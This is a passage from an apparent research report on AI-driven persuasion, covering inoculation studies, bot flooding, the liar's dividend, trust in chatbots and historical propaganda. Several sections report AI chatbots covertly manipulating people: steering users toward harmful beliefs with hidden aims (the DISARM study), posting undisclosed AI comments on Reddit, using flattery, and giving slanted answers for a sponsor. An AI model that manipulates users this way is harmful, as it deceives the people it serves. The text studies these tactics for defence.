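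The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers and a comparison group that hadn't seen the advertisement saw one question about which technique a headline used. Viewers did better by 0.09 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, which means at most 4.5 percentage points more correct answers. The effect of 0.09 was slightly below the 0.10 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

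A similar test on Instagram had a much larger effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports that 375,597 young British users received a 19-second video ad, and that viewers were 21 percentage points better than a comparison group at spotting emotional manipulation. But the test used only one invented headline. On YouTube, the effect ranged from almost nothing to around ten percentage points depending on the headline, so one headline is a poor basis for a general estimate.

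Asking people whether a headline is manipulative prompts them to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation training helps people notice emotional manipulation without such a prompt, and found limited benefits. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) reported better results in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. Their 2,430 British participants used a simulated social media platform containing real misinformation, and inoculation reduced engagement with the misinformation more than labelling posts as false did.

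### Better judgement or more doubt

People can catch more false stories by getting better at telling true from false or by doubting everything. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 SD. That figure can't show which happened, because it doesn't measure how people judged true content.

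Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study radar operators, separates ability from suspicion. It measures ability as:

sensitivity = z(share of false stories judged false) − z(share of true stories judged false)

Here z converts each share into standard deviations. Suppose someone rejects 70 percent of false stories but also 30 percent of true ones. Their sensitivity is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. If they become more suspicious and reject 80 percent of false stories and 42 percent of true ones, their sensitivity is still about 1.05. The share of false stories they reject has risen by 10 percentage points, but the share of true stories they reject has risen by 12.

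In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this method to earlier studies of inoculation games and found that the games made people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes an independent study from 2024 that reached a similar conclusion. *Re-examining the bad news game* then tested one of the games on true and false headlines from India, and again found no improvement in telling them apart.

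Supporters of inoculation responded with a larger analysis. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to call things false but no better at judging them. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more suspicious.

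Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake news that is unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't correct it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, also consider the question open. They report that people already tend to err slightly more often by doubting true news than by believing false news, so extra suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

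This dispute matters for AI persuasion because better judgement would mainly hurt campaigns that mislead people, while general suspicion would also make a chatbot that gives sound medical advice less persuasive.

### How quickly the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants with no preparation lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree by 4.8 percentage points. Those who first read an inoculation message raised their estimate by 7.3 points, so the message seems to have persuaded people as well as protecting them.

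The gap between the two groups was 0.74 SD when the petition came straight after the message, 0.38 SD when it came 8 days later and 0.28 SD after 29 days. People who read the message a second time after about a week were still 0.48 SD ahead of the unprepared group at 29 days, but the difference between one reading and two could be due to chance.

An inoculation game called Bad News, in which players spread misinformation themselves, had an initial effect of 0.78 SD. After nine days the effect had fallen to 0.24 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a second game didn't measurably help. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* notes that many participants dropped out of this experiment, which made a lasting effect harder to detect. Videos could remain effective for a month. Across the experiments, how well people remembered the lesson predicted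 how long its effect lasted better than how motivated they were to resist.

Testing people right after they are trained to resist misinformation may help them remember the training. In two experiments with 503 and 673 participants, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that the training's effects faded quickly without such a test. Most people who see a public information video never take one, so its effect may fade faster than some experiments suggest.

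### Training people against chatbots

Most of this research uses posts, headlines and other fixed messages. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) contrasts inoculation games, which follow a fixed decision tree, with chatbots, whose replies depend on what each user writes. A few experiments from 2026 have tested whether people can learn to resist a persuader that adapts to them.

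*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that would earn a higher reward. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another for money without any specific cause, and the third steered people toward featured hotels.

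Players had 42 percent lower odds of doing what the chatbot asked. In the comparison group, 32 percent agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause, and a reduction of that size would lower the figure to about 22 percent. But the overall result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and participants knew that no real money would change hands. The researchers also tested people right after the game, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

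It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people with higher scores weren't harder to persuade. The game seems to have reduced compliance with both the charity's chatbot and the one asking for money without a cause, which looks more like general resistance than better judgement. Players who paid gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than people who paid in the comparison group, but these groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

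A much shorter lesson can also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers or users can prompt AI to persuade people and that it may present evidence selectively. This warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48 percent, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. The warnings reduced attitude change by only about two to three and a half points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots didn't move people very far even without a warning.

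In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the closest thing to a direct test of technique training against a chatbot, advance lessons about manipulative tactics made no significant difference, though with only about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Across all the groups, 80 percent of participants flagged no manipulative replies. Participants flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4 percent of the time, and followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with these tactics.

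Warnings during a conversation look more promising. Smith and colleagues tested an interface called DISARM on 488 people who asked for advice on subjects such as managing money from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful belief. After the chatbot's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on a tag marked each manipulative reply. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the chatbot's hidden aim. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points toward the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for people without it.

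DISARM's main limitation is that it took its information from the chatbot's own plans, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance. The two annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would dismiss good advice that the interface wrongly flagged. DISARM revealed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactics, and knowing the aim may have been the main reason people resisted. The researchers didn't test whether people who had used DISARM were better at resisting another chatbot without it, so DISARM may protect people only while they use it rather than teach them to resist.

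### Can the public inoculate itself?

Most people will never take a course in resisting chatbots, but repeated exposure to persuasive chatbots might still make them harder to persuade. For this to happen, people have to recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, learn something useful from the attempt and encounter the same tactics again.

People can easily recognise a campaign's chatbot if it introduces itself as one. They are much worse at noticing hidden persuasion, as the bookshop and Reddit experiments showed, so they have little opportunity to learn to resist a sponsor that stays hidden.

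To learn from an encounter, people usually also have to find out that the chatbot misled them. Some participants in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues could do this because they already knew the answer, but political arguments rarely have a known correct answer. McGuire's method solves this problem by pairing a weak argument with a rebuttal. A persuasive chatbot makes its argument at full strength without a rebuttal, which is more like catching the disease than getting the vaccine. Journalists, friends or a rival campaign may supply a rebuttal later, but it won't reach everyone the chatbot persuaded.

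Inoculation fades as people forget it. Everyday encounters with persuasive chatbots have one advantage over a training course: they happen regularly, so they could serve as boosters, provided that people recognise the attempts to persuade them.

A bigger problem is that tactics change. The inoculation videos warn about tricks such as scapegoating and personal attacks, but in the British experiments of 2025, chatbots were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional language may see nothing wrong with a calm list of statistics, even if some are false and the chatbot has left out the ones that favour the other side. Preparing people for particular arguments doesn't solve this either, because a chatbot can drop an argument that isn't working and try another. Umbrella protection might help, but the evidence for it predates today's chatbots.

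A general suspicion of a chatbot's motives may carry over to new situations better than knowledge of specific tricks. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the effect of their warnings varied across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. If people learn from experience that chatbots often have an agenda, a campaign can't overcome their suspicion just by changing its arguments. But the same suspicion can protect false beliefs. Wardle and colleagues describe conspiracy believers who resisted a chatbot's corrections because they considered it naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows".

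So far, there is little sign that experience makes people immune to AI persuasion. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people with more experience of AI were about as likely as others to comply with the chatbot, and people who reported more experience with persuasion were somewhat more likely to comply. These are correlations in a small sample, so they can't rule out a modest benefit from experience.

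Comparisons over time are no more conclusive. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the most effective instructions from the British experiments of 2025, and their chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when there was no notice. Their participants came from Prolific, whose regular users have probably encountered persuasive chatbots more often than most people. If exposure quickly made people immune, these participants should have been hard to persuade. But the researchers used a newer model and chose issues on which persuasion had worked well before, and either choice could hide growing resistance.

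A better test would repeat the experiment every year with the same model, instructions and issues, but with new people from the same population. If attitudes vary as much as they did in the 2026 British experiment, each round would need about 3,000 people to reliably detect a fall of two points, or fewer if researchers adjusted for people's initial views. A falling effect would suggest growing resistance, though people might also have heard the arguments elsewhere, so some of the issues should be new. The test should also include a chatbot that argues honestly for well-supported claims. If its influence fell just as quickly, people would have become more suspicious rather than better at judging arguments.

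An experiment could also provide an answer sooner. Researchers could randomly assign people to have several conversations with either openly persuasive chatbots or chatbots that don't try to persuade them. A few months later, everyone would talk to an unfamiliar chatbot about a new issue. If exposure builds resistance, the people who had talked to persuasive chatbots should change their minds less.

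## When people stop trusting the channel

Suspicion of one chatbot can spread to everything that reaches people through the same channel. Someone who thinks bots write most online reviews has good reason to discount all of them, including the ones from real customers. They can do this without anger or training, just by asking how likely they would be to see the same review if the product were bad.

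### How flooding weakens a message

Suppose someone reads an anonymous post confirming a claim, for example that a factory is polluting the local river. Beforehand, they thought the claim was as likely to be true as false. Honest senders say "yes" 80 percent of the time when such a claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. Bots always say "yes". If b is the share of senders who are bots, the strength of the evidence is the chance of seeing a "yes" when the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing one when it is false:

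evidence in a "yes" = [(1 − b) × 0.8 + b] / [(1 − b) × 0.2 + b]

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs, the reader multiplies their prior odds by the strength of the evidence. A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, so evidence of strength 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

| Share of bots | Chance of "yes" if true | Chance of "yes" if false | Strength of evidence | Belief after one "yes" |
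|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 52% |

When nine senders in ten are bots, a "yes" raises a well-informed reader's belief by only two points. A sponsor who spends more on bots makes each "yes" even less persuasive. A "no" still lowers belief to 20 percent however many bots there are, because only honest senders say it.

The example assumes that people have only the sender's word to go on. AI persuaders usually give arguments, which people can judge without knowing who sent them. But the most persuasive chatbots rely heavily on factual claims that few listeners check, and accepting an unchecked claim still depends on trusting its source.

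### When people misjudge the share of bots

This protection depends on people knowing roughly how many bots there are. If the true share is 90 percent but a reader assumes there are none, one "yes" raises their confidence in the claim to 80 percent, when it should be only 52 percent. They have a 92 percent chance of seeing that "yes" even if the claim is false.

Repetition makes a smaller mistake just as harmful. Suppose nine in ten senders are bots, but the reader thinks only half are and sees ten posts from different senders that all say "yes". The reader multiplies their odds by 1.5 for each post and ends up 98 percent sure. A reader who knew the true share would be only 65 percent sure. If the claim is false, all ten posts will still say "yes" about 43 percent of the time.

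Readers can't detect the mistake from the posts alone, because ten people agreeing about something true look the same as ten bots. They could estimate the share of bots from claims they already know to be true or false, but few political claims are so easy to settle. The members of r/ChangeMyView apparently never suspected that AI had written the comments they were answering.

People may also decide what is fake based on whether they like it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the comments on a March 2024 tweet that carried an AI-generated recording of the Sudanese general al-Burhan. Only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Most commenters distrusted the tweet, but mainly because its story clashed with their political views. Some believed the recording and rejected only the tweet's account of it. If people judge content this way, flooding does little to stop a campaign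 from reaching its own side.

### Why sponsors flood a channel anyway

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", in which an informed adviser with an interest in the answer can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener can learn from the advice, and beyond some point the listener should ignore it. A bot that always says "yes", whatever the truth, is an extreme case.

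In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how a sender can persuade even a fully rational audience by committing in advance to a known way of producing evidence, which they called Bayesian persuasion. In the factory example, suppose readers will sign a petition once they are at least 60 percent sure. With no bots, a reader sees a "yes" half the time and signs. With 50 percent bots, a reader sees a "yes" 75 percent of the time, and it is still just convincing enough. With any more bots, readers who see a single "yes" are less than 60 percent sure, so nobody signs. A sponsor that controlled the whole channel and couldn't hide its bots would therefore stop at 50 percent.

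Unlike anger at a named campaign, distrust of a channel gives no single sponsor much reason to stop using bots. Real channels have many sponsors, and each gains from its own bots while everyone who uses the channel shares the damage to its credibility. A sponsor that holds back only leaves more room for its rivals. Some sponsors may even welcome the collapse in trust, because they want people to doubt true reports more than they want them to believe any particular falsehood.

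### The cost to honest speakers

Readers who can't tell bots from honest people have to discount both. Suppose a river is polluted, and people will stop drinking the water once they are 70 percent sure of it. With no bots, one warning is enough. If half the sources are bots, it takes three warnings that agree, and if 90 percent are, it takes fourteen. Distrust can also last. Exaggerated atrocity stories from the First World War made people doubt later reports that were true.

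Even a warning about fakes can lower belief in real news. For *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues ran an experiment with 897 Canadian participants in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story, in which a court convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made fakes, had really happened.

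People who saw the disinformation video had 16 percent higher odds of calling an item fake, an increase of roughly four percentage points. The effect was about the same for genuine and fake items. They were barely better than chance at telling the two apart, and no better than people who saw no video. Many wrote afterwards that they no longer knew what to believe.

The evidence for this shift is fairly weak. The analysis that found it counted each person's eight answers as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When the researchers calculated one suspicion score per person, the groups didn't differ significantly. But Tulin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which common measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of true information, and AI labels on news have had the same effect. In some of the studies they cite, warnings lowered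 belief in fake news more than in genuine news, so people became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

The value of extra suspicion depends on how much of what people see is false. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, rejecting an extra 4% of both true and false stories means losing 3.8 true stories to avoid 0.2 false ones. In a channel where most messages come from bots, the same suspicion would do more good than harm.

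### The liar's dividend

Distrust also helps people who want to deny something true. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, their theory is that as people learn more about realistic deepfakes, false claims that a genuine recording is fake become more believable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a matter of probability. If a listener thinks a genuine recording is 70 percent likely to be real, the politician can use the remaining 30 percent of doubt to deny it. That doubt grows as people come to believe fakes are common, whether or not they are.

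Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read a report, but in two experiments some watched a video instead. In four experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents.

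After text reports, the claim about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD and the claim blaming opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a claim of misinformation. Blaming opponents didn't backfire even among supporters of the other party, whose support rose by 0.17 SD.

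Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four tests found a gain. It was 0.14 SD, and it came when politicians blamed their opponents just after the 2022 elections. People may trust video more, but the claims also differed. After a video, the politician had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, whereas after a text they could say the story was false. The experiments took place before most people could make a convincing video with AI. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent in the one from late 2022. Video may therefore give less protection against false denials now.

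The experiments don't show that the lie works because people are aware of fakes. In a separate test with 2,996 people, calling a story misinformation gained politicians 0.10 SD more support than apologising, but only 0.06 SD more than a plain denial, a difference that could have been chance. Politicians may have gained about as much from lying before anyone talked about fake news. Or plain denials may work better too now that people know how easily others can fake evidence, but Schiff and colleagues couldn't test this.

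It is also unclear whether the claims worked by making people doubt the scandal. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44 percent of people believed the politician had really made the remark when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35 or 36 percent when the politician called it misinformation. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant change. A single false claim also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. But only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no response from the politician trusted the media to begin with, and nobody heard the same claim week after week, as voters might.

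### What people say about AI, and what they use

Americans have become wary of AI in general. Labow's report for the polling centre AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Many people also object to its use in campaigns. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) cites a survey by the nonprofit AAPC Foundation in which 73 percent called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make images or video for an advertisement, and 95 percent objected to videos of opponents saying things they never said.

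But use keeps growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025. A separate Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that about one in four now use chatbots daily, and that the most common uses are information searches and work. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI to get information rose from 11 to 24 percent across the countries it surveyed.

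Politics and news are a smaller part of this. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. Worldwide, 10 percent use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, as cited in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette (2026) puts the figure at 6 percent in the United States, unchanged from the year before, and 4 percent in Britain.

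The same international survey asked whether people trusted the news they got from different sources. The table combines figures from the Reuters Institute, The Online Citizen and GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an article from a network of investigative journalists:

| Source of news | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| News in general | 37% |
| Search engines | 32% |
| Social media | 22% |
| AI chatbots, everyone | 20% |
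| AI chatbots, people who use them | 44% |
| AI chatbots, people who don't | 17% |

The low average trust in chatbots comes almost entirely from people who don't use them. If about one person in ten is a user, and trust is 44 percent among users and 17 percent among non-users, the average should be roughly 20 percent, which matches the survey. Users, the people a chatbot could influence, trust it more than the public trusts the news.

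Part of this gap must be selection, since people who distrust chatbots have less reason to use them. Experience probably adds to it. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheet and explained their lease can weigh that help against alarming headlines about AI. That help is a good reason to trust the chatbot with spreadsheets, but a weaker reason to trust it on politics, where mistakes are harder to notice and a sponsor has more reason to slant the answers.

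People can also dislike what AI does to society and still believe their own chatbot. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that even among heavy users of AI, 34 percent were negative about it and 23 percent were positive. Trust also differs between products. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 29 percent trusted ChatGPT and 18 percent trusted Google's Gemini. A scandal at one company might therefore do little to make people doubt the chatbot they already use.

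These figures don't measure how much a chatbot can change people's views. Fewer than half of chatbot users say they trust the news chatbots give them, and Press Gazette reports that just 6 percent of people in Britain trust AI answers. Yet British participants in the experiments on notices knew they were talking to an AI and still moved toward its position. Distrust limits persuasion most when it keeps people from starting a conversation.

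### Who gains when open channels lose credibility

If everyone can fake a post or a recording, people have more reason to turn to a source with a reputation to lose. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026) with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two picture quizzes. In one, they had to pick out AI-generated photographs, and only 28 percent of answers were correct. In the other, they had to say where real photographs came from, and 88 percent were correct.

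The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD and lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by about 0.05 SD on average. But over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often than the others. Five months later, 1.1 percentage points more of them were still subscribers, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

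Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but the best outlets can prevent part of the damage. Readers trust such an outlet less than before but need it more, because the alternatives have worsened faster. The newspaper would have appeared worse off in a survey that measured only trust.

But these readers were unusually loyal. Some 94 percent already subscribed, and their average trust in the newspaper was near the top of the scale. The additional visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who have no trusted newspaper to return to. The effect on worry also may not last, since a survey of a different sample a year later found no difference in concern between the two groups.

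The wider trend doesn't favour established outlets so far. The Online Citizen reports that trust in news is at its lowest since 2015 and that social media and video networks have overtaken news organisations' own websites and apps as a source of online news. Jim Egan, the survey's lead author, says people still largely trust the outlets they know best (University of Oxford, 2026). A new or little-known local paper can't rely on that trust.

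Digital signatures could let some speakers prove that their material is genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most authentic recordings carry a signature, a recording without one looks more suspicious. A politician could no longer plausibly deny a signed recording but could more easily deny an unsigned one. Large broadcasters can adopt signatures quickly, so the suspicion would fall mainly on people such as a witness with an old phone.

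Friends and relatives have an advantage as sources because nobody can easily fake someone you have known for twenty years. In the factory example, almost none of them are bots, and a neighbour who has seen the dirty river should be much more convincing than a stranger online. But a neighbour who only repeats a post adds no evidence, and may make the post seem more reliable than it is. How far AI has pushed people back toward personal contacts is largely untested.

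Chatbots may also benefit, even though they help cause the problem. Someone who no longer trusts the posts in their feed can ask a chatbot whether a story is true and get an answer within seconds. They then rely on one familiar source instead of many unknown ones. This leaves them better off if the chatbot is accurate, but if its owner slants the answers, they have moved from a channel they had learned to doubt to one they believe.

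Users can protect themselves by checking a chatbot's sources, and Press Gazette reports that 42 percent of those who use one for news say they always or often click through to them. People tend to overstate good habits, so the real share is probably lower. Checking helps only if the sources are independent of the AI-generated persuasion. If a chatbot cites three websites written by the same operation's bots, the user may mistake one piece of evidence for three.

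## What propaganda at national scale provoked

Governments have often exposed whole countries to propaganda for years, which no researcher could do as an experiment, and historians and economists have tried to measure the results. Their evidence is messier than that from a randomised experiment, but it covers how people respond when propaganda becomes part of daily life, which a single conversation with a chatbot can't show. It suggests that propaganda does provoke backlash, mostly among people who already dislike its source, and that governments can often safely ignore that backlash.

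### Atrocity stories and the doubt they left

In September 1914 the British government set up a secret propaganda office at Wellington House in London. It commissioned books and pamphlets from well-known writers and released them through ordinary publishers, so that readers in Britain and the neutral United States wouldn't know the government was behind them. Much of the material was about German atrocities in Belgium. In May 1915 a committee led by James Bryce, a former ambassador, published an official report on the atrocities that drew on about 1,200 witness statements. The committee didn't question the witnesses itself or publish their names, and it accepted some lurid stories that nobody could later confirm.

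In April 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. The story rested partly on a mistranslation of *Kadaver*, which in German usually means an animal carcass. In December 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that he accepted Germany's denial. Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour politician who had opposed the war, collected this story and many others in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928).

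Readers then became too sceptical. The German army killed about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians in 1914, according to the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer, but many people between the wars came to believe that the atrocities were invented. Ponsonby's book encouraged this belief, although the historian Adrian Gregory later showed that some of its examples were unreliable.

In the United States, the same distrust led to an early attempt to train the public to recognise propaganda. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, taught schools and adult study groups to spot seven devices, such as name-calling and appeals to join the bandwagon. Another, "card stacking", meant presenting only the facts that favour one side, which people can detect only if they know what has been left out. Critics worried that the lessons would make students cynical about everything.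 The institute stopped work in 1942, soon after the United States entered the war.

By then, reports of the Holocaust were reaching the Allied countries. In June 1942 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Germans had killed 700,000 Polish Jews. When Gallup asked Americans in January 1943 about reports that two million Jews had died, 47 percent thought the reports were true and 29 percent only a rumour. That August, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, compared accounts of gas chambers with the old story about boiling corpses.

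Historians such as Walter Laqueur and Deborah Lipstadt have documented this kind of reaction, so the earlier lies almost certainly gave people a reason, or an excuse, to disbelieve the reports. It is much harder to show that people would have believed them otherwise, because the crime had no precedent and the Germans were hiding it. Antisemitism also played a part. In July 1941 Britain's Ministry of Information advised its staff to use horror stories sparingly, and to base them on innocent victims other than Jews. The American judge Felix Frankfurter's disbelief came more from a failure of imagination than from distrust of the source. When the Polish courier Jan Karski described the killings to him in 1943, Frankfurter said he couldn't believe it, but also that he didn't think Karski was lying.

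The disbelief also faded as evidence accumulated. In November 1944, 76 percent of Americans told Gallup that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, although most who estimated the number killed guessed far too low. First World War propaganda therefore probably made true reports less credible for a time, but historians have no comparison group to show by how much.

The British government itself suffered little for its lies. The war had been over for seven years when Chamberlain spoke. In the next war, British propagandists were more careful with atrocity stories, and the BBC gained credibility abroad by reporting defeats as well as victories. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) studied BBC broadcasts to occupied Italy, using monthly changes in sunspot activity, which affected how well the signal travelled. It found that, fifteen years after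 *Falsehood in War-Time*, BBC radio strongly increased violent resistance to the occupation, partly by helping the resistance to coordinate.

### Friendly and hostile listeners

To measure a broadcast's effect, researchers need to compare people who could hear it with similar people who couldn't. Geography often provides the comparison, because a hill can block the signal to one village but not to the next. If reception is otherwise unrelated to politics, differences in how the villages vote are probably due to the broadcasts.

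Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared German areas with better and worse radio signals. From 1929, the Weimar government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts, and radio access helped the party in the election that March.

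Once the Nazis were in power, the effect of their antisemitic broadcasts depended on where people heard them. According to the summary of the study in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced both where antisemitism had historically been weak. The propaganda thus backfired on a large scale under a dictatorship that had silenced its critics. The regime still persecuted Jews in the places where it backfired, since it didn't depend on letters from the public.

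Russian television had similarly uneven effects in Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border, some of which received Russian analogue television while their neighbours didn't. They combined precinct results from the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections with a survey of voters. Russia had just annexed Crimea, so viewers had good reason to know that the broadcasts favoured Russia.

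Russian television was more likely to sway people who had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past. Those who already disliked Russia either didn't react or moved further away from it. Because the region had historically leaned toward pro-Russian candidates, the broadcasts substantially increased the pro-Russian vote overall. The survey indicated that they had changed people's attitudes as well as getting existing supporters to the polls. In a region with a different mix of voters, the same programmes might have reduced the pro-Russian vote.

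A simple formula shows how much the mix matters. If a share s of the audience is friendly and moves toward the sponsor by g points, and everyone else moves away by l points, then:

average shift = s × g − (1 − s) × l

If friendly listeners move four points toward the sponsor and hostile ones move three points away, an audience that is 60 percent friendly shifts by an average of 2.4 − 1.2, or 1.2 points in the sponsor's favour. If only 40 percent are friendly and each group responds the same way, the average shift is 1.6 − 1.8, or 0.2 points against the sponsor.

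### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

More than a decade after Croatia's war of independence against Serb forces, fought from 1991 to 1995, Serbian public radio was still promoting Serbian nationalism. It unintentionally reached listeners in Croatia, because its signal crossed the border and Croats can easily understand Serbian.

DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, tested whether an ordinary radio could pick up Serbian stations in 139 Croatian villages, and calculated signal strength for 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. In a street survey, 78 percent of people who said they could get Serbian radio listened to it at least occasionally, and half listened several times a month. Croatian media experts told the researchers that many listeners tuned in to hear Serbian singers from the Yugoslav era and heard the political content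 while listening.

In Croatia's 2007 parliamentary election, villages that received Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists, and they were also more likely to have anti-Serbian graffiti in the village centre. The researchers estimate that Serbian radio changed the votes of 3 to 4 percent of those exposed to it, which is toward the low end of the effects other studies have found for media on their intended audiences. The moderate nationalist party lost votes, and by some estimates the social democrats gained, so the radio seems to have polarised voters as well as moving them to the right.

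Villages with good reception might have been more nationalist for some other reason, such as their experience of the war. DellaVigna and colleagues checked this against other stations. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on voting, and neither did two popular Croatian stations. The effect of Serbian radio also remained after controlling for distance to the border and to wartime fighting.

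DellaVigna and colleagues also ran an experiment with 80 Croatian students. Some heard clips from Croatian radio only, while others heard Croatian clips mixed with clips from either Serbian public radio or B92, a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats. Both mixes increased hostility toward Serbs, and the one with public radio increased it more. The researchers conclude that most of the effect came from what was said about Croats. The B92 result suggests that just hearing the former enemy also had some effect, but the groups, each with fewer than 30 students, were too small to separate the two effects precisely.

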